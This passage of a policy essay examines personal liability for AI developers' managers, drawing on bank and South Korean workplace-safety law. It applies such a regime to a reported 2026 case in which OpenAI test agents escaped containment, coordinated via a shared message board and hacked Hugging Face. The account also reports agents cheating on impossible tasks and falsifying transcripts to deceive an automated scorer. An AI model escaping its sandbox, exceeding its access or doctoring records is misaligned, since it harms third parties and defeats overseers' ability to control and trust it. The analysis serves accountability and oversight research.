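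"For Richer, for Poorer: Bankers' Liability and Bank Risk in New England ..." examines marital property laws that reduced the personal liability of bankers who married after they passed. Banks whose managers married after the laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression, which began in 1873. Those losses are evidence that the banks took more risk, since better record-keeping can't reduce what a bank loses in a depression.

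Men who married later were younger and may have been bolder for that reason, but age alone wouldn't explain why the effects were strongest among bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Koudijs and colleagues also found no evidence that limiting liability increased investment, which counts against the idea that bankers with more liability were merely timid and withheld useful loans from the local economy.

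These bankers faced a different threat from the one in the SMCR. They lost money when their bank failed, and nobody had to prove that they had failed to take reasonable steps. The study is therefore stronger evidence for putting managers' own wealth at risk than for having a regulator investigate their conduct. At a frontier developer, a founder who still holds all his shares has a great deal to lose if the company collapses. One who has sold $500 million of them has protected that money from a collapse, much as a later marriage protected the New England bankers' wealth. Locked shares and clawback would put some of that money at risk again.

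The comparison with banking is weaker for harm to outsiders. A bank failure ruined the bank's managers about as surely as it hurt its depositors, but an AI model could injure many people while its developer stayed in business.

### Chief executives and workplace deaths in South Korea

South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) relies mainly on the threat of prison. It requires the people who run a business to set up and operate a safety system with enough staff and money. If they neglect this and a worker dies as a result, they face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000). The law took effect in January 2022 for companies with 50 or more employees and for large construction projects, and two years later for companies with 5 to 49 employees.

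That delay let researchers compare companies that the law covered with companies it didn't. Park, Woo and Lee did this in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, using national accident figures from 2017 to 2023. They checked whether injuries and deaths fell more at covered companies than at exempt ones, since a fall at both would suggest some other cause. They found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths, but rates of occupational disease fell significantly in construction.

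The study covers only two years of enforcement, and a new system of inspections and training may take longer to save lives. Small and large companies also differ in ways that can change over time. Exempt companies knew the law would later apply to them, so some may have improved early, which would hide part of the law's effect.

Official death counts from later years look more encouraging. Total deaths fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, though Kim (2024) reports that the government would not credit the law for the drop. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives labour ministry figures for the first nine months of each year.

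| January to September | Workplace deaths |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 |
| 2023 | 459 |
| 2024 | 443 |
| 2025 | 457 |
| 2026 | 366 |

Deaths fell by 28 per cent over the four years, but nearly two-thirds of that fall came in 2026. The ministry credits stricter inspections and companies' own safety work. Construction deaths fell most, by 29 per cent in a year, but Bizhankook points out that such falls are hard to interpret during a building slump, when fewer people are on sites to have accidents. Deaths in manufacturing rose, partly because a factory fire in March killed 14 workers. Deaths fell by about the same proportion at small and large companies in 2026, but the law covered both by then, so comparing them no longer helps isolate its effect.

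Weak enforcement may explain why the law made little difference at first. In August 2025 the research service of South Korea's parliament reviewed all 1,252 cases brought under the law. Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reports that 73 per cent were still unresolved. Courts acquitted 10.7 per cent of defendants, compared with 3.1 per cent in ordinary criminal cases, and suspended 85.7 per cent of prison sentences. The average fine was 72.8 million won, or about $50,000. The research service found a significant fall in deaths only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, which the law had not covered for its first two years.

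Suspended sentences were still the rule in the first half of 2026. Of 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in that period, 36 received suspended sentences and one went straight to prison, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026). A suspended sentence still comes with a criminal conviction, which most executives would dread, but it is far lighter than the punishment the law seemed to call for.

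Companies reacted to the law. Edaily's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reports that their safety budgets have grown faster than their research budgets, while deaths, on what appears to be a broader count, remain above 800 a year. Some of the new effort went into protecting executives. Soon after the law took effect, safety managers described their work in Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*, and one complained about the number of separate inspections. The law's wording encourages this. Bizhankook's review of guilty verdicts found that courts most often cited a missing procedure for identifying hazards (24 cases) or missing standards for evaluating safety managers (22 cases). They cited inadequate budgets in only six, which gives companies a reason to write the procedures first.

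South Korea's Supreme Court made that strategy riskier on 20 October 2026. In June 2024 a fire at Aricell, a maker of lithium batteries, had killed 23 people. Batteries had exploded there three times in 2021 and 2022, and again two days before the fire. Aricell's written rules for risk assessment didn't specifically address the danger of lithium exploding, and the company had stopped carrying out assessments in 2023. *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026) reports that the court refused to count such rules as a hazard procedure. It upheld a four-year prison sentence for the chief executive, who had received 15 years at trial.

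The ruling also defines the person in charge as whoever has the final say over the company's organisation, staff and budget, regardless of job title. A head of safety can take the chief executive's place only if he has received comparable authority and makes the final decisions within his own budget. Under this test, a founder at Ketterby couldn't escape liability by appointing a head of safety whom he can overrule. A safety framework that didn't cover hacking would not help him much if a model then broke into a hospital's computer systems.

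The sharpest fall in deaths came shortly after the 15-year sentence in September 2025, so fear of prison may have contributed to it. The inspection campaign could also explain the fall, and national totals can't separate the two effects.

In Park and Hahn's model (*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, 2024), making executives more responsible doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, because the result also depends on how much control they have over their workers. An executive who can't influence what happens on the factory floor can do little in response to the threat of punishment except produce paperwork. AI executives have firm control over whether to release a model but much less over how it behaves afterwards, so the threat should work better on release decisions.

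A study in the *Journal of Asian Economics*, described in Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes*, suggests that the law may also discourage companies from making long-term environmental and social investments. Lawmakers evidently didn't think that threatening executives was enough. In October 2026 parliament approved fines of up to 5 per cent of operating profit for companies with repeated deaths, according to 최 (2026), in *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*. An AI law that copied this formula would need a minimum fine, since some developers make no profit.

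### Whether good people stay away

The most common practical objection to personal liability is that talented people will refuse to work under it. British banks heard this warning before 2016, and the evidence since then is mostly reassuring but thin. Most firms told the PRA that the SMCR had not stopped them from recruiting people with the skills they needed. The 1,360 applications in a single year also show that banks could still find candidates, but not who declined to be considered or whether the best candidates were among them.

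The PRA found no evidence either way on whether the regime deters people from abroad or from outside finance, because nobody had collected the data. Firms gave its supervisors conflicting accounts. Some interviewees also feared that banks would try to avoid risk by replacing each senior manager with someone from a similar background.

Figures on turnover are even scarcer. More chief executives of British banks left voluntarily after the 2010 bonus code, but this may have been due more to the delay in receiving their bonuses than to fear of blame. PA Consulting's interviewees also described people who stay at the bank but hesitate to take on extra responsibilities, an effect that departure figures would not capture.

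The British experience may also understate how much personal accountability discourages people from taking senior jobs. Bankers had already worked under the approved persons regime, so the SMCR extended a kind of accountability they were used to. And regulators have punished so few senior managers that a well-informed candidate had little to fear. A regime that punished people often enough to deter misconduct might also discourage more candidates, and we can't estimate how many from the British figures.

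The finding most relevant to AI is that some firms told the PRA they struggled to recruit from information technology and digital services, where people knew little about the regime. The PRA attributed this partly to a general shortage of such people. Nearly everyone at a frontier AI developer would come from those fields. They are also in greater demand than bankers, and could move to a university, a hedge fund or a start-up too small for the law to cover.

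Still, most AI researchers would never hold a post on the responsibilities map. They would face something like the conduct rules, which mainly require honesty and ordinary care. If the law covered every large developer, researchers could not avoid it by moving from one to another, and leaving for a smaller employer would mean giving up the computing power that draws many of them to the large ones. A technologist who turns down a bank gives up much less, because most technology jobs are outside finance.

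The type of penalty also affects recruitment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a candidate for head of safety at Ketterby thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a regulator will wrongly penalise her. If the penalty is a $1 million fine, the risk costs her an average of $10,000 a year, which Ketterby could easily add to her pay. If it is a lifetime ban that would cost her $20 million in future earnings, the risk costs her $200,000 a year. Most people think no salary makes up for prison. Reserving bans and prison for dishonesty or conscious recklessness would therefore help recruitment more than lowering the fines.

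An AI regulator could also avoid the PRA's lack of data by having developers report, from the start, how many candidates turn down each post on the map and how long it stays empty. If the head of safety's job went unfilled for months at several companies, the regulator would have grounds to narrow that post's liability or give its holder more power.

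## A full regime applied to the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, wrote its first brief about the incident. That brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no human directed the individual steps. But people had chosen the tests, left some safeguards off, responded to the alarms and restarted the tests after an earlier compromise. An individual accountability regime would judge those decisions.

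### What people knew, and when

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer OpenAI technical report, both published on 26 August 2026, give dates for most of the human decisions. In May the company was training research models that it didn't plan to release. Agents that couldn't get a file they needed began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. *Who Can Say No?* reports the UN panel's finding that engineers didn't understand the wider significance of the traffic until an audit in July.

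On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

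The agents were back on the internet within about a day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked by an autonomous AI agent and had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alarm went off inside OpenAI, and a day later the two companies worked out that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

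According to OpenAI, staff on call knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not. OpenAI also wrote in its August blog post that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report that month it wrote that they "could have", a difference that could matter in court.

Outside investigators looked mainly at the agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI unpaid. But OpenAI set the dates they could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The May training runs and OpenAI's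 own investigation process were out of scope.

As a result, outsiders can read what the agents wrote to one another but not why staff advised against stopping the test in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report includes no employee's reasoning. A lawsuit may reveal some of that reasoning. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over allegedly unsafe testing, claiming that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

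### Whose job it was

This record is too thin to judge anyone at OpenAI. Suppose the same events happened at Ketterby, the invented developer, under a full regime. In its safety framework, Ketterby promises to isolate hacking tests from outside systems, and the law penalises the company if it breaks that promise.

On Ketterby's responsibilities map, the head of safety chooses the tests and the environment they run in, so she would have to explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI left some safeguards off for a good reason, to measure the models' full hacking ability, but monitoring doesn't reduce that ability. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. It estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic,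 because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

Other managers are responsible for other parts of what happened. The head of research approves training runs, so he is responsible for the events of May. The chief technology officer decides what permissions agents have. The chief operating officer runs incident response, so the staff on call in June worked for him. The map has no entry for the shared service, which both training and testing relied on, or for the decision to restart a test after an incident. A catch-all rule would make some manager responsible for each of these, but after the breach the managers would argue about which one. OpenAI's own fixes include clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Suppose that at Ketterby the chief operating officer approved the restart.

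Vetting would probably have made little difference, since no published account suggests that anyone was dishonest. A licence for incident responders might have helped more, because they would have had to pass a staged exercise much like the 27 June alarm.

### What the managers would have signed

Ketterby's sample attestation covers only releases, so it would not have applied to the research model behind most of the attack. The regime would need a separate attestation for dangerous tests, and the chief operating officer would sign it before restarting them.

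The officer could truthfully have signed a statement that his staff had closed every way out of the test environment that they had found. If he had signed one saying that the agents could not reach the internet, it would have proved false within about a day. He wouldn't have been lying if he believed it, but a careful officer would have refused to sign such an absolute statement.

A more useful sentence would read, "I have asked the people named below, and to my knowledge nobody has seen agents contact one another or reach the internet without permission." If he had asked the staff on call on 27 June, they could have told him about the message board, and he could not have signed. If he had asked only the engineers who rebuilt the service, the sentence might have been true, but the list of names would have shown that he had not asked the on-call staff.

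The regime would have had its best chance of preventing the breach at this point. Several people already knew the important facts, and the form would have required one person to collect them. The regime might still have failed, because the rebuild had wiped the message board, and he could have learned about the board but concluded that the problem was over.

### Who had to report the May traffic

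Under a rule like the British one, the engineers who saw the traffic in May could have met their duty by reporting it through Ketterby's internal procedures. Once the head of research knew, he would have had to make sure the regulator was told, and the general counsel would have sent the report. With a 72-hour deadline running from 26 May, the regulator would have known by 29 May, about six weeks before the breach.

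That assumes the traffic was reportable. LawAI's proposed list of observable events would have made it so, but California's law would not, since even the July breach didn't meet its threshold.

A regulator might not have understood in May what the company's own engineers had missed, especially if it was receiving many similar reports. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity. But if the regulator had asked which manager would look into the traffic, somebody would have had a reason to understand it. A second report about the same message board, at the end of June, would have been harder to dismiss.

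The duty to disclose would have mattered much less in July because, unlike in the Medicare case, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points to the more serious delay, the week in which OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible for the breach.

### Reasonable steps and liability by position

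The table applies two fault standards to Ketterby's staff: the British reasonable steps test, and liability by position, as under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine.

| Person at Ketterby | What they did | Reasonable steps | Liability by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Took no action on the May traffic | Liable if he knew, or if his staff had no clear way to tell him | Unclear, because he didn't control the July tests |
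| Head of safety | Ran the tests without monitoring | Arguable; much harder to defend if she knew about May or June | Liable, because she could have required monitoring |
| Engineer on call | Advised on 27 June against stopping the test | Not covered, though she must still show ordinary skill and care | Not liable, unless she could stop the test herself |
| Chief operating officer, who didn't ask about earlier warnings | Approved the restart | Probably liable | Liable |
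| Chief operating officer, who asked and was wrongly reassured | Approved the restart | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Chief executive | Knew nothing until 20 July | Probably not liable, if he delegated and supervised sensibly | Liable, because he could have stopped the tests |

The chief operating officer has a real defence under the reasonable steps test. His staff repaired the flaws they had found, and the agents then used one that nobody knew about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. But the UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". An expert also told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach,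 though he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup.

The case against him is that he restarted the same kind of test two days after learning that agents had taken over an internal system. Asking what the agents had been doing, or waiting until monitoring was in place, would have taken some time. A tribunal would probably expect him to have done at least one of these, whether or not he could have built a perfect test environment.

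Under liability by position, the chief executive would clearly be liable. This is a bad result because his only sure way to avoid conviction would be to stop running hacking tests, which developers need to decide what safeguards a model requires before release.

What counts as reasonable steps will also change with experience. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see cyber incidents carried out by agents as foreseeable. In early July 2026 a manager could say, fairly plausibly, that he had never imagined hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company, but a manager who ignored a similar alarm today could not plausibly say the same.

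### The penalty

Suppose the regulator finds that the chief operating officer was careless, but not dishonest, in failing to ask about earlier warnings. A ban or a criminal charge would be excessive. The FCA's formula for fines counts a full year's income when a breach lasted less than a year. If he earned $5 million in that year and the regulator set the fine at 10 per cent, he would owe $500,000, or $350,000 if he settled early. Ketterby could pay his lawyers but not the fine. The safety director on the board could also cancel some of his locked shares.

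A $350,000 fine could be enough to deter him. Suppose waiting two more weeks would have cost him a $100,000 bonus, and restarting carelessly raised his chance of being fined by 50 percentage points. The fine would then have an expected cost of $175,000, so waiting would be the better choice.

The engineers who saw the traffic in May would pay nothing if they had reported it within ten days. The engineer on call shouldn't pay for an honest misjudgment either. Ketterby would have to cover Hugging Face's losses whether or not any manager was at fault. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and a standard based on intent would hold nobody accountable in this case.

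### Many small decisions

Several ordinary choices together made the breach possible. Engineers gave the agents a shared service for installing software. The hacking test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were impossible by mistake, according to Wijk and colleagues, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198. Other people left the monitoring off, let a test continue and approved a restart.

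If each choice was reasonable given what that person knew, nobody is liable under the reasonable steps test, even though the combination was dangerous. Ketterby could reduce the problem by making the head of safety sign for the whole test setup, including the tasks, the connections and the monitoring. But she would be vouching for dozens of people's choices, and a tribunal might accept that she couldn't have foreseen how they would interact. Only the company can reliably be held liable in that case.

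### Conduct that no human ordered

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to treating the incident mainly as a fault in the models, which they argue shifts blame away from the people who built and ran the agents. In their view, the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and only weak rules, so they did what the company had set them up to do.

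The unsolved tasks support part of this argument. But some agents found the message board, judged that the others were doing something wrong and refused to take part, so the setup doesn't fully explain the behaviour. A regime based on reasonable steps can mostly avoid this dispute, because managers' accountability depends on what they did to control the agents, whatever caused the agents' behaviour.

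It still assumes that permission comes from a person. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. No manager knew that the question had come up. Managers of human staff can draw on long experience of what employees do when nobody is watching, but there was no such experience with a thousand agents working together. Tucker and colleagues quote the UN brief, which says that applying liability to advanced AI raises difficult questions about causation and reasonable care. They think existing corporate liability is already a sufficient basis for action. That argument is strong for companies but weaker for individuals, because a tribunal would have to decide how much strange behaviour a particular manager should have expected.

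### Internal use and work by AI agents

The breach happened before any release, and some of the activity that led to it was hard to classify. Ketterby's chief technology officer could say he approves internal use, and that a test isn't use. The head of safety could reply that she chose the tests but he set the agents' permissions. In May there was no hacking test, only training. A law could avoid these arguments by basing duties on what a model can do and what it can access. Any model capable of serious hacking that runs with safeguards off would then need a named manager, whether the company called the activity training, testing or deployment.

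The agents' speed is harder to deal with. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, too many for anyone to read as they appeared. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after a alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants shutdowns to be fully automatic eventually. If an AI monitor then wrongly dismisses a warning, no person will have made that decision.

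*Who Can Say No?* would make a named person answer for each standing instruction that AI agents carry out, so someone at Ketterby would be responsible for the monitor's settings. The rule works well if that person set the threshold carelessly. If they tested the monitor properly and it missed one warning in a thousand, a tribunal would have to decide whether that error rate was acceptable, and the industry has not agreed on an acceptable rate.

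AI agents can also spoil the evidence. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, though only on a small scale. The agents did this to hide their cheating from an automated scorer that they expected to read the transcripts. The investigators had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, because there was too much material to read. Before fining a manager based on such logs, a regulator would need copies that the agents could not have altered, and a person would have to read the passages that the case depended on.
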